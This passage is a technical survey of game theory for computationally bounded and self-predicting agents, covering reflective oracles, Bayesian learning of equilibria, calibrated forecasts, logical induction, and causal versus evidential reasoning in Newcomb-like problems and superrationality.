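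Randomizing does not help a player who loses because it cannot compute the answer. Suppose two players guess a hidden bit, and a player who is right takes 1 from a player who is wrong. If only player 2 can compute the bit, player 1 is wrong half the time and loses 0.5 per round on average, however it randomizes.

Players who can choose their own budgets may have no equilibrium. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) describes a game in which two players compete to solve more puzzles. At n = 1,024 there are ten puzzles. To solve one, a player must find an input that makes a one-way function produce a given output. The inputs are 10 bits long in the first puzzle, 20 in the second, and so on up to 100 in the tenth. Trying every input therefore takes about n steps for the first puzzle, n² for the second, and so on up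 to n¹⁰ for the tenth.

When n is large, any polynomial-time program can reliably solve only a limited number of these puzzles, and a program whose running time is a higher power of n can solve one more. So whatever two programs the players use, either player could do better with a slower program that still runs in polynomial time. The game therefore has no equilibrium, not even an approximate one. This result assumes that some one-way functions are exponentially hard to invert. Halpern and colleagues compare this competition to Bitcoin mining, in which miners use increasingly sophisticated machines.

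If the players instead face a single puzzle with an n-bit input, they do have a polynomial-time equilibrium. Both submit a random string and almost certainly fail, but no polynomial-time program would do noticeably better. With unlimited computing power, both would solve the puzzle.

The arms race does not arise in Kosoy's theorem because each player has a fixed range of budgets and is compared only with rules that have smaller budgets. The theorem's games also have a fixed set of actions, whereas the players' solutions in the puzzle game get longer as n grows. A player in Kosoy's equilibrium might still gain a lot from a larger budget, as player 1 would in the hidden-bit game.

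### When thinking has a price

So far, players could compute up to a limit without losing utility. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) instead subtracts the cost of computation from a player's utility. In one example, a player sees a large odd number and may say whether it is prime. A correct answer pays $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and declining to answer pays $1. In classical game theory, the player should compute the answer however long the number is. But a correct answer pays only $1 more than declining, so the player should decline if computing it costs more than $1. A player in Kosoy's theorem would answer once its budget was large enough for a fast primality test.

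A game can lose all its equilibria if computing lowers the players' payoffs. Halpern and Pass consider rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Each player chooses a program. A program that always makes the same choice lowers its player's payoff by 1, and a program that randomizes lowers it by 2.

Suppose this game had an equilibrium in which player 1 randomized. The expected payoff from randomizing is an average of the payoffs of fixed choices, so at least one fixed choice does at least as well. That choice also carries a penalty 1 smaller than randomizing does, so player 1 would switch to it. The same goes for player 2, so both must make fixed choices. But then any player who is not already winning would switch to the choice that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium if randomizing carries any extra penalty, however small.

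A game may have no equilibrium even if ordinary randomizing is free. Suppose the first 10,000 steps of computation don't affect a player's payoff, but later steps reduce it. A program that tosses a fair coin at most T times can produce only probabilities that are whole multiples of 1/2ᵀ, so it can't choose each of three actions with probability exactly 1/3. It can come very close by tossing the coin twice, assigning one action to each of three results, and starting again on the fourth. If 10,000 tosses haven't selected an action, which has a chance of about 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰, the program plays rock. This gives an approximate equilibrium with a tiny error. Kosoy's theorem allows for the same kind of rounding when a player chooses evenly among three tied actions.

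Halpern and colleagues show that a strict time limit can have the same effect as a penalty for computation if players have another use for their time. In their game, each player may take at most T steps. The players first play Matching Pennies and then print as many characters as they can. Whoever prints more gets a bonus of 1. Generating a random bit takes at least one step, so a player who randomizes could instead build its best fixed choice into its program, do no worse in Matching Pennies, and print more characters. Two players who make fixed choices are not in equilibrium either, so the game has no equilibrium.

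Kosoy's construction avoids both problems because utility depends only on the input and the players' actions, so a player gains nothing by leaving part of its budget unused, and tossing a coin never lowers its payoff. The existence proof also requires that randomizing carry no penalty. If it did, a mixture of two equally good programs would be worse than either, so the set of best advice distributions might not be convex and Kakutani's theorem would no longer apply. Halpern and Pass likewise prove that an equilibrium exists under conditions that include randomizing without penalty.

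Even their theory penalizes players only for running a program, not for working out which program is best, on the grounds that experienced players may already know. Kosoy similarly assumes that the advice is already available.

### Approximating a reflective oracle in the limit

The original existence proof for reflective oracles gives no way to compute one. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give a method in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), but it shows only that an oracle is limit computable, which means that an ordinary program can produce an endless series of estimates that converge to the right value. We can stop the program at any time and take its latest estimate, but we can't tell whether it has run long enough for that estimate to be close.

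The program searches for an oracle by trial and error. It lists all possible queries in order and keeps a table of the oracle's probability of answering 1 to each of the first few, rounded to a grid. To test a table, it runs the machines in those queries for a limited number of steps, using the table to answer their oracle calls. If a machine makes a query outside the table, the program stops that run and counts no output from it. The table fails if the outputs observed so far contradict one of its answers.

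When a table passes, the program extends it with another query, a finer grid and longer runs. If every extension fails, the program goes back and changes an earlier entry. Suppose the table lists 0 as the oracle's constant answer to the liar machine's query about itself. Once the runs are long enough for the liar machine to finish, the machine returns 1 almost every time. The entry should have been 1, so the program rejects the table.

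There are finitely many tables of each size, and because a reflective oracle exists, its rounded answers provide a path of extensions that never fails. The program therefore revises each entry only finitely often, and the entries' limits form a reflective oracle. But the number of tables grows very quickly. With ten queries and probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/1,024, there are already about 10³⁰.

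The search has no computable time limit, as we can show with another player that does the opposite of what is predicted. Suppose an ordinary program could compute a reflective oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. Let M be a machine that uses this program to estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query (M, 1/2), then returns 0 if the estimate is above one half and 1 otherwise. M is deterministic, so the oracle must always answer correctly whether M returns 1. The estimate is accurate enough for M to determine that answer and do the opposite, which is a contradiction. The liar machine avoids this contradiction because it receives only a single random answer and cannot compute the answer's probability.

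The same idea shows that reflective oracles cannot in general replace a halting oracle. If some program could solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle, it could do so with the limit-computable one. A machine could then use that program to determine when the oracle's estimates have settled, compute the odds, and contradict them.

More recent work extends these results but does not provide faster algorithms. Wyeth and colleagues construct limit-computable oracles for machines with more than two possible outputs, and limit-computable strategies for learning players. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* explains what the randomness achieves by comparing these oracles with deterministic ones. For any deterministic oracle, the best predictor of programs that use it makes forecasts that those programs can approach in the limit but cannot compute. A stronger oracle makes these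 forecasts computable, but it also allows more powerful programs, which cannot compute the forecasts of their own best predictor. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor is itself one of the programs that use the oracle.

### Reflective oracles with limited resources

Another way to make a reflective oracle computable is to require correct answers only about programs that finish quickly. The post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* first shows that the obvious version fails because the oracle would still have to predict every program that halts. In that version, each query includes a number n, and the oracle must be right about what a program does in a number of steps polynomial in n. A short program can run a very long computation for n steps and, if the computation has not finished, ask the oracle what the same short program would output with 2ⁿ in place of n. Writing down 2ⁿ takes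 only about n steps. Starting from n = 10, the next two values are 1,024 and a number with 309 digits. After a few calls the limit exceeds the length of the computation, and the answer passes back through the calls to the first one.

The post fixes this by setting one limit for the whole chain of calls. For a problem of size n and an increasing function f, every program the oracle has to predict must finish within f(n) steps, and every query must have length at most f(n). The same applies to any programs that those programs query. If a program exceeds these limits, the oracle may answer anything. Within them, the oracle must satisfy the usual reflection conditions exactly. Only finitely many queries are short enough, and the post argues that a consistent set of answers therefore exists and is computable.

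The post does not give a running time for this computation. A complete table for queries of up to 20 bits has about two million entries, and each additional bit doubles that number. Filling in the table is also a fixed-point problem. Fallenstein and colleagues showed that answers to the players' queries in a game give a Nash equilibrium, so computing those answers is at least as hard as finding an equilibrium.

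Two theorems in the post suggest how powerful such an oracle is. The first covers problems that an ordinary program can solve with about f(n) bits of memory, even if it takes exponential time. The computation is split into a chain of programs, each of which runs a few steps and then queries the oracle about the next program, which continues from there. Each program finishes quickly, although the chain may be extremely long.

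The second covers problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. A program guesses a solution at random and returns 1 if it is correct. If the guess has 20 bits, each solution comes up with probability 2⁻²⁰. A single call can test whether the program returns 1 with probability greater than 2⁻²¹, and so whether any solution exists.

These results are preliminary. The post describes them as about two hours' work, and a commenter found the proof of the memory theorem unclear and the existence proof not yet rigorous, but expected the existence proof to work. If the memory theorem is correct, no polynomial-time program can act as such an oracle when f is a polynomial, unless every problem solvable with polynomial memory is also solvable in polynomial time, which most complexity theorists doubt. If the theorem holds and they are right, an exact predictor for fast programs would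 have to be much slower than the programs it predicts. Kosoy's predictors avoid this slowdown by allowing errors.

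## Predictors learned from play

Players with reflective oracles and Kosoy's bounded players both start with predictors that are already consistent with one another. Economists have asked whether players can instead learn to predict one another from experience. In the usual setting, the same players repeat one game for infinitely many rounds, and everyone sees all the actions after each round. A strategy for the repeated game specifies the probability of each action after every possible history. Players discount later payoffs. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round of delay reduces a payoff's value by 10%.

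A Bayesian player begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the others' strategies. It updates the prior by Bayes's rule after each round and always plays a best response to its current beliefs. Such a player follows CDT, because when it compares two actions, it holds fixed the others' strategies and their actions in the current round. Its choice may still causally influence their later actions, because they will have seen it.

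### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that Bayesian players eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player's prior contains a grain of truth. This means that the prior gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Each player has to know its own payoffs but not anyone else's.

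The proof first shows that the players learn to predict. Let w be the prior probability that a player gives to its opponent's true strategy. The player then assigns every history at least w times its true probability. Because relative entropy adds up from round to round, this bound limits the total error of the player's forecasts over the whole game. Suppose the opponent has two actions, heads and tails, and let d be the difference between the forecast and the true probability of heads in a given round. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected sum of 2d² over all rounds is at most ln(1/w). If w is 1/1,000, this limit is about 6.9, so the forecast is off by 0.1 or more in at most about 345 rounds on average, even if the game never ends.

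Once all the players forecast accurately and best-respond to their forecasts, they are close to an equilibrium. They may still have false beliefs about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by changing what the strategies prescribe after those moves to match the beliefs, which gives an equilibrium with nearly the same course of play.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* illustrates the condition with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players get 3/4 if they both cooperate and 1/4 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each prior covers only strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, then defect forever. The best response to any such prior is also a strategy of this kind, so both players have a grain of truth. They either cooperate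 forever or both defect from some round onwards. But if the priors also include tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last action, the best response is no longer among the strategies they cover.

### Why an open mind is not enough

No prior lets a player learn to predict every possible strategy, because for any forecasting rule, some strategy does the opposite of what the rule predicts in every round. A player therefore cannot secure a grain of truth by giving some weight to every strategy, and its prior has to favour some strategies over others.

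In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) asked whether players can choose a suitable set of strategies without already being in equilibrium. One of his examples is Matching Pennies, where Player 1 wins if the sides match. The set has three strategies: toss a fair coin every round, always show heads, and always show tails. Suppose both players give these strategies prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

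| Round | Player 1's forecast of heads | Player 1 shows | Player 2's forecast of heads | Player 2 shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | Heads | 0.55 | Tails |
| 2 | 0.28 | Tails | 0.77 | Tails |
| 3 | 0.19 | Tails | 0.50 | Tails |
| 4 | 0.12 | Tails | 0.50 | Tails |

After two rounds, player 2 has seen both heads and tails, so it concludes that player 1 is tossing a coin. It is now indifferent between the two sides and may as well keep showing tails. Player 1 wins every round from the second onwards, while player 2 keeps attributing its losses to bad luck. Player 2 has updated correctly and chosen best responses throughout, but its prior gave no weight to player 1's actual strategy, which was to show whichever side player 2 showed first.

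The same thing can happen when the players want to coordinate. If two drivers with priors like these start on opposite sides of the road, each may switch permanently to the side the other chose first. They then crash in every round, each convinced that the other is choosing at random.

A larger set of strategies does not remove the problem if it is what Nachbar calls neutral. A neutral set does not depend on the payoffs, and it treats the players and their actions symmetrically. It includes trivial variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, and it does not shrink when a player gains an action. For every randomizing strategy in the set, it includes a pure strategy that takes only actions the randomizing one might take. For example, the set of all strategies that a finite program can carry out is neutral.

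Nachbar's theorem covers games in which neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that never does worse than any alternative. If the players are impatient enough, there is no neutral set of strategies for which both players can learn to predict every pair of strategies in the set and also find best responses within it. In Matching Pennies, this is true no matter how patient the players are.

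To see why, suppose player 1 uses a pure strategy from the set. Some strategy for player 2 beats it in every round, and by neutrality the set also contains at least one such strategy. Player 1 could avoid losing every round by tossing a coin. So if the pure strategy is a best response, player 1 must think player 2 is so unlikely to use the strategy that beats it that player 1 could not learn to predict that strategy. Allowing randomizing strategies does not avoid the problem, because if one of them is a best response, so is every pure strategy it might end up following.

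Nachbar claims only that cautious priors do not guarantee successful learning. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar 2003) extends the result to a more general diversity condition. Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. Under this weaker requirement, rational learning of equilibrium is possible in a class of games that includes coordination games. The crashing drivers therefore show only what can go wrong with a poor prior.

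### Private payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, do not restrict the players' priors or learning rules. They assume instead that each player's payoffs include small random amounts that only that player knows, drawn once before play from a continuous distribution.

Consider a version of Matching Pennies in which player 1 gets 1 + ω for matching on heads, 1 for matching on tails and 0 otherwise. Suppose for now that it cares only about the current round. If it forecasts heads with probability q, it is indifferent only if

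q(1 + ω) = 1 − q.

For a forecast of 0.48, ω must be exactly 1/12. Player 1's forecast depends on the history and its initial beliefs about player 2, not on its own ω. Ten rounds have 1,048,576 possible histories, so there are at most that many forecasts for the eleventh round, and each corresponds to only one value of ω. Even over infinitely many rounds, these values form a countable set, so a draw from a continuous distribution has probability 0 of equalling any of them.

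So player 1 is never indifferent and always shows one side with certainty. The same is true of player 2 if its payoffs also vary. As before, two players who make fixed choices in Matching Pennies cannot both have accurate forecasts, so in every round at least one of them forecasts badly.

The proof for players who care about the future is harder, because they might use predictable patterns of threats and rewards. Foster and Young show that such patterns do not let both players learn to predict each other in two-player zero-sum games whose equilibria use every action, if the private variations are small enough. With probability 1, at least one player's mean squared forecasting error does not tend to zero, and play does not settle near equilibrium.

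The theorem requires exact maximization. A thermalizer does not need an exact tie between heads and tails to play both. It can show heads 48% of the time because its forecasts slightly favour tails.

### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solved the grain of truth problem with strategies that use a shared reflective oracle, the device that answers questions about programs that call it. Their set contains every computable strategy, and it also contains a best response to any suitable prior over the set. The construction has three steps:

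1. List all the programs that can toss coins and call the oracle. Some of them may never finish, but the oracle assigns the missing probability to the available actions, so each program defines a complete strategy.
2. Give every program a positive weight, such as 2⁻ⁿ for the nth one. A program with the oracle can compute forecasts from the resulting mixture, and each player uses the mixture as its prior.
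3. Estimate the discounted payoff of each action under this prior, and use the oracle to choose between them. The resulting strategy is itself a program that calls the oracle, so it was on the list all along.

Each player therefore gives positive probability to the other players' best responses. If the opponent's strategy is the twentieth program on the list, its weight is 2⁻²⁰, and by the earlier bound the player should expect at most about 693 rounds in which its forecast is off by 0.1 or more.

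In 2016, Leike and his co-authors wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies convergence to an approximate equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the earlier paper had not constructed the set of strategies the theorem needs. They construct this set and prove convergence. They also drop the claim that all the players have to know that the others are Bayesian, and they allow any finite number of actions.

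One difficulty in Wyeth and colleagues' proof is that a program can approximate the weights of some priors only from below. These weights may add up to less than 1, and updating on a history requires dividing by a probability that the program cannot compute directly. They write a program that contains its own description, queries the oracle for the probability it would itself have given that history, and divides by the answer. The resulting mixture still gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that each listed strategy gives it.

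In repeated Matching Pennies, players who discount the future heavily end up showing heads about half the time. A Bayesian player always has a best response that does not randomize, but computing it may require more power than any program on the list has. The best responses on the list settle exact ties by calling the oracle, which may answer at random.

This also explains how the construction avoids Nachbar's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for what the t-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite. It therefore differs from every deterministic program on the list in at least one round. The set contains this randomizing strategy but none of the pure strategies that the strategy might end up following, so the set does not meet the theorem's neutrality condition.

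Foster and Young's theorem does not apply either, because it requires payoffs that can take any real value in an interval, but the payoffs here are computable. The oracle can also produce exact ties, because how it completes programs that never finish affects the players' forecasts. In the example above with ω = 1/12, these completions can help make the forecast exactly 0.48.

### Players who do not know the game

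A Bayesian player may never learn to play well if it does not know the game. Suppose two players are playing Matching Pennies without knowing it, and a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two of every three rounds, and player 2 wins the other. Either could do better by changing its strategy.

Suppose player 2 is patient and starts out 90% sure that showing tails even once would make its payoff 0 in every later round. It expects at most about 0.1 per round from showing tails and about one third from always showing heads, so it keeps showing heads and never discovers its mistake. Player 1 can get stuck on its own sequence in the same way. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein call such priors dogmatic and show that they can keep players away from equilibrium forever, even though each prior gives the truth positive probability.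 Players who know the payoffs cannot hold these particular beliefs.

Thompson sampling adds the exploration that these players lack. The player draws one hypothesis about its surroundings at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts as if it were certainly true. It keeps each hypothesis long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, then draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, 99% of the total weight lies in the next 44 rounds.

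If all the players use Thompson sampling with a suitable prior over the environments that a program with the oracle can compute, then for every positive ε, the probability that each is playing an ε-best response tends to 1. This holds in any computable game, including one long game with no repeated rounds. The players need not know at the start that other players exist. Because some reflective oracles are limit computable, ordinary programs can approximate these strategies in the limit.

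The guarantee covers only what a player can still achieve from its current position. If showing tails really ruined player 2 forever, a Thompson sampler might try it, lose everything, and count as optimal from then on because no action could help. The players also may never learn what would happen after moves they stop making, so their strategies may not be subgame perfect.

A Thompson sampler draws one hypothesis and evaluates actions causally within it, but it does not follow CDT with respect to its beliefs as a whole. An agent that did would weigh all its hypotheses together, as the dogmatic player does when it avoids exploring.

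Wyeth and colleagues also apply their construction to Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own future actions instead of planning them. It chooses the action that looks best, assuming it will later act as it predicts. With a reflective oracle, the agent's actual strategy can be among those it considers possible. Self-AIXI treats its latest action as evidence about what it will do later, so Wyeth and colleagues class it as evidential. A version that did not update on that action would be causal for one step.

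### Calibrated forecasts

Players can also forecast without a prior over strategies. In fictitious play, for example, each player uses the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as its forecast for the next round and best-responds to that forecast. In Matching Pennies, these frequencies approach one half, even though neither player typically randomizes.

Matching frequencies can hide a serious failure. Suppose two drivers make these forecasts:

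| Rounds | Driver 1's forecast that driver 2 keeps left | Driver 1 keeps | Driver 2's forecast that driver 1 keeps left | Driver 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0.51 | Left | 0.49 | Right |
| Even | 0.49 | Right | 0.51 | Left |

Each driver keeps left half the time, which is close to what the other forecasts, but they crash in every round.

Calibration detects this error. A sequence of forecasts is calibrated if, in the long run, the event happens in a fraction r of the rounds in which the forecast was r. (Values of r that the forecaster hardly ever uses do not count.) Driver 1 forecasts 0.51 in every odd round, but driver 2 keeps left in none of them, so driver 1's forecasts are not calibrated.

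Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, proved that if two players best-respond to calibrated forecasts of each other's actions, the long-run frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, in which a player who knows only its own action has no reason to switch. Formally, a distribution π over pairs of actions is a correlated equilibrium if, for every action a of player 1 and every alternative b,

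Σ π(a, c) · [u₁(a, c) − u₁(b, c)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over player 2's actions c, and if the same condition holds for player 2.

The proof uses the rounds in which player 1 took action a. In each of these rounds, a was a best response to player 1's forecast. Expected utility is linear in the forecast, so a is also a best response to the average of those forecasts. By calibration, that average matches how often player 2 took each action in the same rounds, so the condition above holds up to an error that vanishes over time.

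*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* also shows the converse, that for every correlated equilibrium there is a calibrated learning rule that leads the players to it. Calibration alone therefore does not determine which correlated equilibrium they reach.

A deterministic forecaster cannot guarantee calibration, because an opponent who knows its forecasts can always do the opposite. A forecaster that randomizes can guarantee it, as long as the opponent acts before seeing the forecast that is drawn. *Calibrated Forecasts and Game Dynamics* (Hart, 2018) presents joint work with Foster on smooth calibration, a weaker requirement that a forecaster can meet even if it announces its forecasts in advance.

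Smooth calibration groups nearby forecasts together. One way to express the idea is to require that

(1/T) · Σ w(fₜ) · (xₜ − fₜ)

tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows, for every continuous function w. Here fₜ is the forecast in round t, and xₜ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster alternates between 0.50 and 0.51, and its opponent shows heads after the first forecast and tails after the second. Ordinary calibration fails badly, because heads follows one forecast every time and the other never. A continuous w gives nearly the same weight to both forecasts, so the two errors almost cancel.

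The crashing drivers also pass this test approximately, so smooth calibration helps only if the players respond smoothly too. Suppose all the players see the same public forecast f of everyone's action probabilities, and each responds with a mixed strategy that varies continuously with f and is nearly a best response to it, as a low-temperature thermalizer does. Let g(f) be the players' mixed strategies after forecast f. Smooth calibration makes the long-run average of w(f) · (g(f) − f) zero for every continuous w. Each component of g(f) − f is continuous, so we can use it as w, and the long-run average of its square is therefore zero too.

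In almost all rounds, the forecast therefore nearly equals the strategies that the players use in response to it. Each player nearly best-responds to those strategies, so together they play an approximate Nash equilibrium. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs. This result does not contradict Foster and Young's theorem, because the players here randomize even when one action looks slightly better.

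All of these players evaluate their actions causally within a round, because they hold the forecast fixed while comparing actions. They ignore how an action might affect later rounds, so strict best responders follow CDT fully only if they do not care about the future. Players with smoothed responses also depart slightly from CDT within a round.

### Learning to predict computations

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues describe a predictor that learns about mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output. Each day it assigns a probability to every statement in a growing list, and it revises these probabilities as a theorem prover settles more of the statements. The paper treats the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement costs its current probability and pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true.

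The traders in this imaginary market are fast programs whose purchases vary continuously with the prices. A predictor is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while its possible losses stay limited. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one by finding prices each day at which the traders considered so far have almost nothing to gain. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that these prices exist, and a program can compute them, though extremely slowly.

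A logical inductor can also handle statements about its own forecasts. One such statement, for each day n, is "the price of this statement on day n is below one half". If the price were below 0.45 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share whenever it was below 0.45, and less as the price rose, down to zero at 0.49. Every statement it bought would be true, so each share would pay 1, for a profit of more than 0.5. By waiting for each purchase to pay out before making the next, the trader would limit its risk and make unlimited profits. A similar trader could profit from selling if the price stayed well above one half. The prices must therefore approach one half.

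A price of 0.4999 still makes the statement true and a price of 0.5001 makes it false, but no trader can exploit this forever, because a continuous trading rule cannot switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5, and the predictor sets its prices in response to the traders' rules. Unlike the reflective oracle and Kosoy's predictor, a logical inductor needs no randomness to handle the liar sentence, because requiring traders to use continuous rules serves the same purpose.

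A logical inductor makes forecasts but does not choose actions. An agent that used one would be causal if it estimated the utility of each action with the other players' choices held fixed, and evidential if it estimated its utility conditional on taking each action.

### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) combines learning and choice in one criterion of rationality. An agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it picks an option, states the reward it expects (between 0 and 1), and then receives the actual reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option for each decision and promises a reward for it.

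The criterion first requires that the agent not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing its recommendations. The agent may go on ignoring the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions. One way to build such an agent is to auction each decision among hypotheses. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, so hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money.

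Suppose the agent repeatedly plays the hidden-bit game, where passing gives a reward of 0.6 and guessing correctly gives 1. A hypothesis that recommends guessing 0 and predicts a reward of 0.9 will get only about 0.5 per test, so its record worsens by about 0.4 each time. The hypothesis that recommends passing and predicts 0.6 is accurate. The agent therefore learns to pass almost always. If a hypothesis can compute the bit, it can recommend the correct guess and accurately predict a reward of 1, and the agent learns to follow it.

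Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove a folk theorem for such agents when they repeatedly play a game against one another. Roughly, the criterion allows the agents to converge to any outcome in which every player gets more than it could guarantee for itself.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, a player can guarantee only 0.25 by defecting, so the agents can settle on mutual cooperation, which gives each 0.75. Suppose each agent expects 0.75, and a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a payoff of 0.8. If both agents happen to test defection in the same rounds, each receives only 0.25 per test, 0.55 less than predicted. Both may then reject the hypothesis and go on cooperating, as long as they keep testing it occasionally.

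A CDT agent that cared only about the current round would defect. The agents in this theory don't have to defect, because they judge an option by the rewards that followed when they took it. They don't consider what reward another option would have brought against the same action by the other player.

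## Copies, correlated choices and the limits of causal counterfactuals

Unlike the agents that test promises, causal players hold the other player's choice fixed when they compare cooperating with defecting. Better predictions therefore don't make them cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as before.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
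| Player 1 cooperates | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Player 1 gains 0.25 by defecting whatever player 2 does, so a causal player 1 defects whatever it predicts.

### Defecting against an exact copy

If defection is action 1 for two agents that share a reflective oracle, each agent's machine E returns 1 with probability (0.25 + 1) / 2 = 0.625, whatever the other agent does. This is above one half, so the oracle always answers 1 and both agents defect. The same happens if the agents are exact copies, which can predict each other perfectly. Each copy gets 0.25, whereas each would get 0.75 if both cooperated.

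The other predictors in this theory also lead mostly to defection. A bounded strict maximizer almost always defects, because its forecast is about 0.25 higher for defecting than for cooperating. A thermalizer at T = 0.1 defects about 85% of the time. Even if the oracle's answers to the two players are correlated, a player that learns its own answer and then holds the other's fixed still gains 0.25 by defecting, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

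So the poor result doesn't come from a forecasting error. It comes from the causal counterfactual C. When an agent plays against its copy, the program W that simulates the whole environment runs the agent's program A twice, once for each player. The causal counterfactual replaces player 1's call to A with the action under consideration and leaves player 2's call alone. Another function, C*, could replace both calls:

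C*(cooperate) = 0.75 and C*(defect) = 0.25.

Fallenstein and colleagues require C to agree with W about the action A really takes. If A always takes the same action, both functions meet this requirement. With C* in place of C, the machine E would return 1 with probability (0.25 − 0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.25, so the oracle would always answer 0 and the copies would cooperate. The oracle's forecasts are correct in both cases, so their accuracy can't determine which function a rational agent should use.

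### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have mostly debated this choice using Newcomb's problem, in which a closed box holds $1,000,000 only if a predictor expected the agent not to take a second box containing $1,000.

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) compares the causal and evidential calculations. Let m be the probability that the closed box is full. A causal agent uses the same m for both options, so taking one box is worth $1,000,000 · m and taking both is worth $1,000 more. An evidential agent uses the probability conditional on each choice, so if the predictor never errs, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, and Jean-Pierre Dupuy all saw a direct analogy with the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the copy's choice corresponds to the prediction.

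Causal theorists reply that nothing the agent does now can change the contents of the closed box. A friend who could see inside would advise taking both boxes, whether the closed one was full or empty. People who take one box end up richer, but only because the predictor gave them a better pair of boxes to choose from, and each of them still left $1,000 behind. Likewise, an agent that cooperates with its copy gives up 0.25 and does nothing to make the copy cooperate.

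Critics reply that causal agents would themselves prefer to make decisions differently. An agent that could bind itself before the prediction would commit to taking one box, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box. Kosoy (2015), in *Superrationality in arbitrary games*, therefore expects a causal agent that can rewrite its own program to replace CDT with something better. But an agent that first gets the chance to change after the predictor has inspected it has no causal reason to give up the second box.

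The causal theorist evaluates an act in the agent's actual situation, while the critic evaluates a way of deciding by how well agents that use it fare. But the critic can't treat every correlation as a reason to act. If a pleasant habit and a disease are correlated only because they share a cause, giving up the habit doesn't lower the risk of disease. A theory that recommends cooperating with a copy but keeping the habit has to explain why the copy's choice would be different if the agent chose differently, but the risk of disease would not.

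### Superrational players

In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone determines the right choice in a symmetric game, everyone who reasons correctly will make the same choice. The players therefore need to compare only the outcomes in which they all act alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection, so they cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality. It doesn't apply directly to asymmetric games, where the players may not have the same actions.

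Kosoy extends the idea to arbitrary games by letting causal players choose programs instead of actions. Each program reads the other players' programs before it acts. One such program cooperates if the opponent's code begins with a copy of its own, and defects otherwise. Two of these programs are in Nash equilibrium, because any player that switched to a different program would face defection and get at most 0.25.

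Similar programs can also enforce worse outcomes. Suppose each program cooperates with probability p if it recognizes its own code in the opponent's, and otherwise always defects. Each player then gets 0.25 + 0.5p. When p = 0.1, each gets only 0.30, but a player who submits a more cooperative program gets at most 0.25. Kosoy's zero-temperature equilibria are the limits of thermalizers' play as the temperature falls to 0. They exclude two unconditional defectors here but allow these programs for every positive p.

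Kosoy describes such a program as an endless tower of threats. It punishes any departure from p, any failure to punish such a departure, and so on. The proposed remedy, the metathreat hierarchy, limits the tower's height. At level 1, each player chooses a rule that uses m coin flips to respond to the opponent's action. The rule must have at least one action that remains possible whatever the opponent does. Any pair of such rules then determines a unique probability for each player's actions.

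Suppose both players always cooperate in response to cooperation, and cooperate with probability 2⁻ᵐ in response to defection. If each cooperates with probability c, the rules require

c = c + (1 − c) · 2⁻ᵐ,

so c must be 1. However small the chance of forgiveness is, it leads to full cooperation. If one player changes its rule to defect against cooperation with probability 2⁻ᵐ, both players end up cooperating only about two thirds of the time when m is large. The player that changed its rule then gets about 0.58 instead of 0.75. If it always defects, it gets about 0.25.

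When a player considers a new rule at this level, it holds the other player's rule fixed, but the other player's action can change. Kosoy believes that mutual cooperation is the only level-1 outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but has not proved it. In a reply to a comment, Kosoy adds that the cooperative rules are not an equilibrium if mutual cooperation is worth less than the average payoff when only one player defects. Here that average is 0.5, so if mutual cooperation were worth 0.4, both players would gain by making cooperation slightly less likely. Kosoy's proposal leaves open whether higher levels always lead to outcomes that nobody can improve without harming someone else.

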